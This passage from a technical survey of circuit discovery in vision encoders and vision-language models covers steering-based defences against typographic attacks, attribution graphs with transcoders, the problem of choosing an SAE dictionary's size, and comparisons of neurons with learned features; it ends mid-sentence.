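The researchers chose the steering strength that cut successful attacks by 90%, so the small loss of accuracy is the more informative result. Clean accuracy fell by just over one point for overlays and by seven points for text along the border. Steering along an equal number of random edges reduced accuracy by a similar amount but stopped far fewer attacks.

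In a second test, CLIP had to match pictures to captions, some of which had been altered by inserting words for dangerous things such as weapons. Steering with the circuits for three kinds of weapon reduced how often CLIP retrieved altered captions from 11.7% to around 5%. Steering with random edges reduced it to about 9%, so roughly two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on having the right circuit.

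Both tests support the claim that the circuits contain components that matter for these errors. They are weaker evidence for the value of edges, because the steering changes a component's output before it reaches any receiver and so affects all of that component's connections. A circuit of heads might have worked just as well. Żukowska and colleagues also didn't compare steering with other defences against typographic attacks.

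### Neurons and features as nodes

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), first presented at a 2023 workshop, describes an earlier defence against typographic attacks that used neurons. The method scores each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the first neuron's activation by its estimated influence on the second. It keeps the neurons with the highest total scores, a fixed number per layer, and repeats the selection until it stops changing. It uses connections to choose neurons, but does not choose among the connections.

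In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, the method recovered every neuron in a car-detecting circuit that other researchers had found by hand. Rajaram and colleagues also used it to find neurons that read text in CLIP. When they tested CLIP on traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written over them, removing the text circuit raised accuracy from 3% to 87%. The model had to choose only between red and green, so guessing would give 50%, and the figures aren't comparable with those for 1,000 classes. Still, selecting whole neurons was precise enough to block much of the text's influence, and it is unclear whether selecting edges would work better on the same attacks.

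Later work has made node-based circuits more reliable and easier to interpret. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds provable guarantees that a circuit's neurons stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* analyses 6,600 SAE features and builds circuits from SAE features.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used transcoder features as nodes and added weighted links between them. They studied how image encoders recognise icons for abstract concepts, such as a face with flames for "angry". They hypothesised that the encoder reaches the abstract concept through concrete ones, such as fire. They tested the same OpenCLIP encoder that Żukowska and colleagues used, as well as DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Replacing all of CLIP's MLP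 blocks with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

For each icon, Ding and colleagues start from the score for the right concept and trace the positive links backwards, dividing the credit in proportion to the links' weights. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to the score, they get 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit, and each divides its share among the features that feed it. Features for colours and simple shapes received the most credit throughout, but the share for objects and abstract ideas grew in later layers. For icons with written words, credit in CLIP followed a separate route through text features, and this route was much weaker in DINOv2. Human judges found a specific relation between the concrete and abstract concepts in 74.6% of a sample of high-credit links, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs.

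The circuits contained an average of 162 out of 589,824 features. Adding noise to the features that carried half of the credit cut the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold, while adding noise to the same number of random features outside the circuit had almost no effect. That control may be too easy, since about 95% of features are inactive on any one image.

A second experiment showed that the circuit is far from sufficient. With only its features intact, the score for the right concept was about as low as with a random circuit. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features recovered half of the score, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. If that means 4% of all the features outside the circuit, it would be about 23,600 features, or most of those active on a typical image, though Ding and colleagues call it a small complement. The circuit does seem necessary, because restoring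 the other features did not help when a random circuit took its place.

Vi-CD's circuits are faithful, but their completeness is untested, whereas Ding and colleagues' circuits are necessary for the prediction but not faithful on their own. Their sizes, about 200 edges and 162 features, are not directly comparable because Vi-CD's edges cover a whole class and connect components with no clear label, while Ding and colleagues' features have readable labels but explain a single image.

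### From image encoders to whole VLMs

These findings are relevant to VLMs because many of them, including LLaVA, use a CLIP encoder. But a class circuit explains only one class score, whereas a VLM's encoder passes on vectors for many patches, which may hold details that classification doesn't need. In models like LLaVA, the encoder also receives only the picture, not the question, so its circuits can help explain how a VLM recognises bananas, but not how the question leads it to count them or how it writes the answer.

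No published edge circuit seems to span the encoder, adapter and decoder of a VLM that generates text. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply what they call "Edge Activation Patching" to the VLMs LLaVA and BLIP-VQA, but they patch the whole output of attention layers and MLP blocks and leave out the decoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces connections in Gemma-3, but between learned features.

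Juanico (2026) made the closest attempt with ordinary components in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, scoring edges in the decoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. The model had to write the coordinates of a box around a partly hidden object. Juanico ranked the edges by their estimated effect on the half of the decoder's final vector most closely tied to writing the coordinates, then made two other rankings using the remaining half and a random half. Only 27 of 100 candidate examples were suitable for scoring.

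Ablating the top 100 edges lowered the share of correctly located objects by about 3 percentage points under each ranking. With 200 edges, the loss was 9.7 points for the ranking tied to coordinates, 19.2 for the remaining half and 16.6 for the random half. The edges most involved in writing the coordinates are therefore only part of what the model needs to find the object. Juanico didn't test whether any set of edges is enough by itself, so none has been shown to be a faithful circuit.

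Extending Vi-CD to a full VLM would take a lot of compute. Even with shared attention inputs, testing each of the 23,577 edges in a 784-head decoder once on 128 examples would take about 3 million forward runs, compared with about 260,000 for ViT-B, and each run would need much more compute. Treating each token position separately would multiply the number of runs further. EAP-IG needs far less compute, and researchers already use it on text-only decoders, as in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026). But it performed poorly on image encoders, so it is doubtful that its rankings would give small, faithful circuits for a VLM, which contains an image encoder.

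## Case studies with learned features

Connections between heads and MLP blocks show where information goes, and learned features can help show what the information is. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues published in February 2026, presents the first framework for tracing circuits of learned features in a VLM. They trained a transcoder to replace the MLP block in each of the 34 decoder layers of Gemma-3-4B. In the resulting "replacement model", all MLP computations pass through a few active features. They then traced how these features affect each other and the answer on a single prompt.

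### Building an attribution graph

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings (including the image tokens), the features active at each layer and position, the most likely output tokens and a set of error nodes. Researchers build it in five steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record the activations.
2. Freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the on-or-off state of each feature at their values in that run. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier outputs.
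3. For every source s and later target t, calculate the edge.
4. Add an error node wherever a transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP block it replaces.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.

The edge in step 3 is

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (virtual weight from s to t)

The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the amount by which t's input changes when s's activation rises by 1. It depends on the direction that s adds to the residual stream, the direction that t responds to, and the frozen attention heads and normalisation between them. Virtual weights that pass through attention hold for one prompt only, unlike the fixed links that Dunefsky and colleagues describe.

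Suppose a feature for "three" at the last token of the banana question receives these inputs:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Group of three" at an image token | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "Banana" at an image token | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "Pair of objects" at an image token | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Embedding of the word "many" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error node in an earlier layer | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

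Ignoring constant terms, the feature's input is the sum of the edges, 3.0 + 0.4 − 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.6. Pruning every edge weaker than 0.35 would remove only the "many" edge and leave 2.3. The error node supplies 0.4 of the total, which the graph does not explain.

The sum is exact for the recorded run, but it can be misleading about interventions. If a researcher sets "group of three" to zero, the graph predicts an input of −0.4. The real feature cannot go below zero, and features missing from the graph might become active.

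Freezing attention also hides part of the explanation. Suppose the virtual weight of 0.6 comes from a head that gives the image token an attention weight of 0.4 and passes on 1.5 units for each unit it reads. With an attention weight of 0.8, the edge would be 6.0 instead of 3.0. The graph takes the 0.4 as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to that part of the picture. This could matter a great deal for some behaviours, since *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found that some of the heads that settle conflicts between a picture and learned knowledge control the flow of information, while others write the answer directly. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, lists newer circuit-tracing software that also covers attention.

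The graph is readable mainly because it is pruned. With up to 48 active features per token in each of 34 layers, 256 image tokens can have about 418,000 active features. Yang and colleagues consider at most 7,500, then keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence and enough edges to account for 98%. The pruned graph usually has fewer than 2,000 features. These thresholds apply to influence within the frozen graph, so keeping 80% of the influence is not the same as achieving a faithfulness of 0.8.

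### Training the transcoders

Yang and colleagues trained the transcoders on 360,000 examples: 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Three-fifths of the examples include an image, but a passage has 2,048 tokens and an image only 256, so image tokens make up less than a sixth of the total. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, 64 for every dimension of the residual stream, and the whole decoder has about 5.6 million. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

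Yang and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the fraction of the variance in the MLP block's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The error was lower in every layer for transcoders trained on text and images than for transcoders trained on text alone, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. They inferred that visual information makes the model's representations easier to explain. However, they tested each kind of transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the error may be lower only because image tokens are easier to reproduce than text.

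*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the error. Its transcoders for the same model, a quarter as large, left 4.9% of the variance unexplained on average. Even a small error in each layer can matter in a replacement model, because each transcoder works on a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier ones.

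Many features in the early layers were dead, meaning they hardly activated over a long stretch of training. The share was much higher in layer 3 than in layer 15. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early layers may contain densely overlapping information from the image encoder, which a larger dictionary might separate. They also lack a reliable way to identify features for colours, patterns and other low-level properties, so their circuits probably explain the first stages of processing an image least well. *FTC*, which introduces a transcoder based on Fourier functions, reports fewer dead features in CLIP, so a different design may help.

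### Arithmetic, fingers and planets

Yang and colleagues labelled features by looking at the texts and images that activated them most strongly. For image tokens, they also used maps of the regions the encoder attended to. They then manually grouped features with similar roles and added up the edges between each pair of groups.

In the arithmetic case, the input was a picture of an incomplete equation, 1 + 2. Features for numerals were active in the lower layers, and visual features for "3" were active in the middle layers. One of these usually responds to charts, around the 3 on an axis, and others respond to groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model seems to do part of the calculation visually. But they also found features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and suspect that these perform the addition. They acknowledge that it is hard to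 distinguish features that help calculate an answer from features that only represent it. If the "3" features only represent the answer, the graph shows where the answer appears but not how the model adds.

The second case is a common error, in which the model answers "5" when asked how many fingers are on a six-fingered hand. The logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as "7" or "1". Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image tokens, through a visual feature that combines "hand" with "five", to the answer "5". They found no feature for six, although the model has features for groups of three. They therefore think it more likely that the encoder fails to represent the sixth finger properly, but they don't rule out that the decoder ignores it. Their main text gives a somewhat different account, in which features for "6" exist but features for hands outweigh them.

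The missing "six" feature is weak evidence that the encoder failed. The graph traces causes of the model's actual answer, so pruning would remove a "six" feature that was active but had little effect on that answer. A weak feature might also miss the top 48 and end up in an error node. Other work on conflicts between pictures and learned knowledge suggests that the failure is in the decoder. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) argues that VLMs take in the visual evidence but give it too little weight. One could test this by training a small classifier to tell five-fingered from six-fingered hands using only the image tokens. If it succeeded, the encoder would not be the cause of the error.

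In the third case, the model identified a picture of Mars. A general visual feature for planets led to more specific ones and finally to one that combined the planet's appearance with its name. This last feature had the largest effect on the answer. Features for planets also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although neither was in the picture. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association that the model has learned.

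This case includes the only intervention whose result they describe. Feature steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

new stream = old stream + (target activation − current activation) × feature direction

Subtracting three times a feature's direction, for example, switches the feature off if its activation is 3.0. Yang and colleagues switched off the middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and switched on those they had found in a circuit for a picture of Earth. Features in later layers and the final answer changed to concepts related to Earth. Yang and colleagues call this circuit patching because it moves part of one circuit into another.

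The result is good evidence that these features influence the answer, and the change in later features supports the proposed order of events. The evidence would be stronger with a control, such as moving an equal number of other active features from the Earth run. The result also doesn't show that the association with space shuttles affects the answer.

Across the cases, features combining visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Other studies support late convergence. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT and found that image and text representations were mostly separate, with more overlap in deeper layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found gradual convergence using a language model's existing SAEs. But *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that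 the delay does not occur in every language model. The numeral features in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic case also suggest that simple concepts can converge earlier.

### What the case studies can show

A case study of this kind can show that a mechanism is plausible and suggest what to test next. The six-finger case, for example, provides a specific hypothesis, which a list of 40 attention heads would not. But a case study can't show how often the mechanism operates, because each graph describes one prompt. All the cases also come from one model, whose image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, which is unusual for a decoder.

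Yang and colleagues say they aim to find minimal subgraphs, but they did not show that any circuit was minimal, even in the weakest sense that Hadad and colleagues define. They also did not measure faithfulness or completeness. Human experts decided which features to include and how to group them, so the size of the final diagram partly reflects their judgement. A circuit with ten nodes may represent hundreds of features. Grouping can also hide effects that partly cancel out. If two features in a group contribute 2.0 and −1.5, the diagram shows a single edge of 0.5.

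Labelling features also involves judgement. Yang and colleagues added 20 to 100 related images to the examples for each case, such as 30 pictures of sea otters for a sea otter circuit, and found that this made the features much easier to interpret. But a feature for any wet, furry animal would also respond strongly to those 30 pictures, so the extra examples could lead to a label that is too specific.

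The interventions ran on the replacement model, which may respond differently from Gemma. If the transcoders leave out a backup mechanism, for instance, an intervention could change the replacement model's answer but not Gemma's. Repeating the Mars experiment in Gemma, by adding the same directions to its residual stream, would test whether its answer changes too.

The computation required explains some of these limits. Building one graph took 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, but collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues explain that a text of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of useful examples of what features respond to. An image adds 256 tokens, but most images are too simple for each token to activate distinct features, and in bad cases all 256 together are no more informative than a single text token. The encoder also adds computation.

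Researchers may have less work to do as they share their dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents a set of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 3. The set includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several layers. Yang and colleagues used transcoders that each cover one layer, and often saw many near-duplicate visual features in a graph. They think a cross-layer design might help.

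### Joint dictionaries for images and text

Learned features for a VLM can come from joint sparse autoencoders as well as transcoders. Shu and Li propose this method in *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper. It breaks down image and text activations together into shared features. In LLaVA, they found strongly correlated pairs of visual and verbal units for concepts such as food and animals. Interventions suggested that units in early layers are necessary for connecting images with meanings, while those in later layers are increasingly sufficient to steer what the model writes. They report similar patterns in several kinds of VLM.

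A joint dictionary could make circuits smaller. If pictures of bananas and the word "banana" activate the same feature, a circuit that covers both needs one node instead of two. But joint features, like other SAE features, are less suited to tracing a calculation step by step than transcoder features are.

Another risk is merging representations that the model keeps separate. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found that the same concept can have different directions for images and text, even in models that map both into one space. They prefer to train separate dictionaries and align them afterwards. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) also reports that ordinary SAEs struggle to learn concepts that apply to both images and text. This agrees with what Juan and colleagues found for numbers in Gemma4-12B.

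As a compromise, *VL-SAE* shares activations between images and text, but not directions. It uses one encoder, so that similar images and texts activate the same units, and a separate decoder for each kind of input. Dhimoïla and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, offer some support for concentrating on shared features. In the embeddings they studied, shared features carried the whole signal that matches images with text, and removing the features specific to one kind of input did not harm performance. That result concerns matching, though, and a VLM that has to count bananas or read a chart may depend on visual details that have no counterpart in the text.

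Whichever dictionary researchers choose, a feature circuit that works for one task may stop working when they add the circuit for another. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, selected sets of SAE features for different reasoning tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B. Steering with one set could improve accuracy modestly, but steering with two sets together reliably reduced it, even when Zhou kept the overall size of the change the same.

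### The problem of dictionary size

A model has a fixed number of heads and neurons, but researchers choose how many features a dictionary contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries don't eventually settle on one correct list, which would make the choice of size important. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested SAEs of different sizes on two text-only models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

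They test completeness by stitching, which means adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations better, the feature supplies information that it lacked, and they call the feature novel. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice, so they use the feature to replace its nearest equivalents in the smaller SAE. There are too many combinations to test, so they classify features by the cosine similarity of their directions to those in the smaller SAE, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2.

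By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary were missing from a dictionary half the size. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Average reconstruction error kept falling as dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.33 with 24,576 and 1.21 with 49,152, so even the last doubling reduced it by about 9%. The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and these figures don't show how large a complete one would be.

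To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilds each of 49,152 directions from 2,304 simpler ones, using about four at a time. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on the model.

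This is strong evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the real units, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein feature may contain something that none of its parts captures. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

Dictionaries can learn features for combinations of concepts because training rewards sparsity. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one.

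In this example, explaining a single picture of a blue square takes one feature from the larger dictionary or two from the smaller one, while explaining a task that covers all nine combinations takes nine features from the larger dictionary or six from the smaller one. Feature counts therefore depend on the dictionary's size and on whether the circuit explains one input or a whole task. Yang and colleagues explain one prompt per graph, which favours highly specific features. They trained transcoders in three sizes to compare how many features were dead, but did not test whether the circuits changed with size.

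### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting also makes it harder to compare circuits from different dictionaries, because one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, that split into one feature for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. A circuit might grow from one node to three even though the model has not changed.

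*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting in SAEs for a text-only Gemma model by training simple classifiers to recognise the first letter of a word. Each classifier can use only a fixed number of features. Accuracy barely changed for the letter N when the classifier could use two features instead of one, but it jumped for L, which indicates that L is split across two features. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

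Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops responding in particular cases because a more specific feature has taken over. Suppose a dictionary has features for "yellow" and "banana". Since bananas are usually yellow, training can use one fewer active feature by including yellow in the direction for "banana" and leaving "yellow" off. The "yellow" feature then responds to lemons and taxis but not to bananas. A researcher who built a circuit for questions about colour from pictures of lemons would find "yellow" and might consider the circuit complete, but it would fail on bananas.

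*A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary can therefore add missing features while making existing ones less reliable. These measurements come from text, but absorption occurs because training rewards using few features, which applies equally to dictionaries for VLMs.

### Replies to the objection

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable for steering a model, where success is easy to measure. It is less satisfactory for explanation, because two sizes might yield different explanations of the same answer that both pass the available tests. Reporting which parts of a circuit appear at every size would at least show how much of the circuit depends on the choice of size.

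Another reply is to train one dictionary with several levels of detail. In a Matryoshka SAE, a small group of features has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and larger groups that contain it add detail. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), found that these dictionaries arrange an image encoder's concepts in a hierarchy. *SAE++* (2026) also learns visual concepts at several levels, using a chain of SAEs. With a hierarchy, a researcher can describe a circuit at a coarse level and add detail where necessary. Someone still has to choose the levels, so the choice of size remains, though it is easier to examine.

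Features can also be useful without being canonical. Pach and colleagues attached an SAE to the image encoder of LLaVA-like models and increased the activation of single features. The generated text then read as if the image showed a panda, or included polka dots and shipwrecks in the titles of scientific articles. Such steering can work even if a feature can be split further, but it is not evidence that the model normally uses the feature in that way.

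A researcher could also fix the dictionary in advance. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* trains a VLM's adapter so that image tokens fit the existing SAEs of its language model, whose features are easier to label than visual ones. Images and text then share the same dictionary of features. But its size was still chosen for text, and a VLM trained to fit the dictionary may work differently from an ordinary one.

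The most direct way to avoid choosing how many features to learn is to return to neurons, whose number is fixed by the model. This option looks better than it once did, because Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features in language models.

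## Experiments that compare units of different sizes

The controlled comparisons between units of different sizes use text-only models, so we can only infer what they imply about VLMs. That inference is reasonable for a VLM's decoder, which has the same kinds of parts as a text-only model, but weaker for the image tokens, which far outnumber the words in these test sentences and may spread information differently.

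### Neurons and learned features on one task

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. The paired counterfactual sentence begins with "The athletes", which makes "do" correct. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked components on 300 such pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. They kept the top-ranked components, replaced the rest with averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness at different circuit sizes.

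The result depends heavily on which numbers count as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues also tried the activations of its hidden layer, which are neurons in the stricter sense. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and its row of the output matrix is (0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2), it adds (0.6, −0.2, 0.8, 0.4) to the residual stream. Keeping this contribution takes one component if the units are hidden activations, but four if they are output coordinates. In a real model, the row has thousands of entries.

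Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP block applies its non-linear function to each hidden activation separately, which makes the model more likely to use single activations for distinct purposes. The block does not apply such a function to its output coordinates, so single coordinates are not favoured in the same way.

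### Relevance patching

When Arora and colleagues ranked components with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Switching to relevance patching (RelP) closed the gap. RelP runs the model normally but computes gradients through a linear approximation of it, which follows three rules:

1. Attention weights and normalisation factors stay fixed at their values in that run.
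2. The activation function normally multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. In the approximation, σ(x) is a constant.
3. Where the model multiplies two varying numbers together, each receives half the usual gradient.

The score of a component is then

score = (a − a′) × (gradient of the logit difference in the approximation)

where a and a′ are its activations on the original and counterfactual inputs.

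The rule for activation functions helps where the function is flat. At x = −1.28, the function's output is about −0.28 but its slope is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient gives almost no credit to anything that acts through this point. RelP instead uses σ(−1.28), about 0.22, as the slope, and multiplying this by the input gives the output of −0.28. The rule for multiplication halves the gradient to prevent double counting. If the model multiplies 2 by 3, the usual method credits each number with 6, for a total of 12, although the product is only 6. Halving the gradient credits each number with 3.

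With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in this study. Arora and colleagues used RelP's approximation only to rank neurons and tested the circuits in the original model, so approximation errors could worsen the ranking but not inflate the scores. Neurons also did well when the ranking used no counterfactual sentences, which is useful for behaviours where matched pairs are hard to construct.

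The figure of 200 neurons leaves out the attention heads and the connections between neurons. The test ablated only the kind of component under comparison, so the attention heads, which carry information from a subject to a distant verb, kept working. A description of how the neurons interact is much longer than a list of them. When Arora and colleagues added connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

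A case study suggests that some of these neurons are interpretable. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP found 257 important neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Arora and colleagues still consider circuits of this size too large for a person to interpret easily without automatic grouping and labelling.

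Nikankin and colleagues found far larger circuits of position-specific neurons in VLMs, but they used integrated gradients, so their experiment would be worth repeating with RelP.

### Consistency and specificity

Faithfulness and completeness don't show whether a circuit describes a whole task, or whether it is specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested these two further properties on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and built circuits either from attention heads and whole MLP blocks or from single MLP neurons.

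For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top 10% of components by attribution score. The task circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits. Consistency is then a matter of how much of each per-example circuit the task circuit covers:

reuse = average over examples of (components in both circuits) / (components in the example's circuit)

Suppose three banana photographs give the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. Heads A, B and C each appear in at least half of the circuits, so they form the task circuit. They make up 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the three circuits, for an average reuse of 0.67.

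For specificity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of the other tasks:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on the same task when ablating another task's circuit)

If ablating the counting circuit costs 60 points of counting accuracy and ablating other circuits costs 35 on average, the gap is 25 points. Li and Subramani also measured necessity, which is the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating random components of the same number and type, as a share of normal accuracy. They ran everything with two attribution methods, RelP and the integrated-gradients method EAP-IG:

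| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks: EAP-IG / RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG / RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Coarse circuits were therefore consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of neuron circuits. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

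Much of the result for coarse circuits comes from the MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for an addition problem contained an average of 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and hardly any heads. Ablating nearly every MLP block would damage almost any task, so a low specificity gap is expected. The circuit also leaves too few MLP blocks outside it for a random control of the same composition, which makes the necessity scores for this model hard to interpret. The circuits in the Llama and Qwen models contained more heads but were no more specific under EAP-IG. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The study therefore shows little about circuits made only of heads, which are common in work on VLMs.

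The low reuse of neurons is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. If the top 10% were random for each example, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples, and reuse would be practically zero. A small set of neurons does recur, and ablating it does considerable damage, but it is only a small part of what the model uses on any one example.

A circuit that keeps only the components shared across examples can leave out the ones that produce the answer. In name completion, ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy stayed at 100% after they ablated the 256 features common to at least half of the examples. Ablating each example's own top features instead made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features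 that select the name vary from one sentence to the next.

### Features against neurons again

In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons, although one might expect them to combine the advantages of both units. Average reuse was 17.3% for SAE features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with 91% or more on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for SAE features and 29.7% for neurons. Li and Subramani also tried a dictionary four times as large on three tasks, and it made little difference to reuse.

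The average task circuit had 226 features or 2,242 neurons, with similar necessity and specificity. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all neurons, almost 24,000 per example, but only the top 10% of features with a nonzero score, about 1,000 to 3,000. The feature circuits thus started out roughly ten times smaller, and the experiment doesn't show how far the neuron circuits could shrink before losing their effect. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, who found the two units equally sparse in a different test.

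Li and Subramani's size comparison also used EAP-IG, and Arora and colleagues found that neurons matched features only with RelP. The SAEs described the whole residual stream, where one feature can summarise the effects of many earlier neurons. The SAEs also left up to 53% of the variance unexplained in one layer, and Li and Subramani kept this unexplained part intact during ablation. Feature circuits may well be smaller for some tasks, but a fair test would search for the smallest circuit of each kind that reaches the same faithfulness and completeness.

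The attribution method can affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. The scores from EAP-IG and RelP had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an IoU of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. For neurons, the IoU between methods was 0.16. Researchers who compare two units with a single method may therefore be measuring how well the method suits each unit.

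### Why percentages don't compare across units

Gemma 2 2B has a total of 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, and 239,616 MLP neurons. A circuit with 10% of the components could therefore be a list of 23 heads and blocks, which someone could read in a minute, or a book-length list of almost 24,000 neurons.

Percentages can also make a large part of the model look small. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If all 23 parts are MLP blocks, as they nearly are in some of Li and Subramani's circuits, they make up 10% of the model's parts but contain 211,968 neurons, or 88% of the total. A circuit of 200 neurons would be less than 0.1% of the neurons, but it would have almost nine times as many parts to explain as the 23 blocks.

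Neither percentages nor raw counts can therefore rank explanations that use different units. Percentages usually favour small units because a model has so many of them, and raw counts favour large units because each one contains so much computation. Either measure works for comparing two circuits made of the same unit in the same model. Comparisons across units need further measures, such as how much of the behaviour each circuit reproduces and whether researchers can explain what its parts do.

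### Pruning at several levels at once

One way to avoid choosing a unit in advance is to let the search choose. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, attach an adjustable mask to every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron. Each mask m is a number between 0 and 1 that mixes two activations:

activation used = m × (original activation) + (1 − m) × (counterfactual activation)

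Training adjusts all the masks together. It penalises differences between the circuit's output and the model's, wrong answers, and the number of open masks. At the end, every mask becomes either 0 or 1, and closing a block also closes everything inside it. The search can remove an irrelevant MLP block in one step, and may keep a few hundred neurons in another block.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits for three tasks had these sizes:

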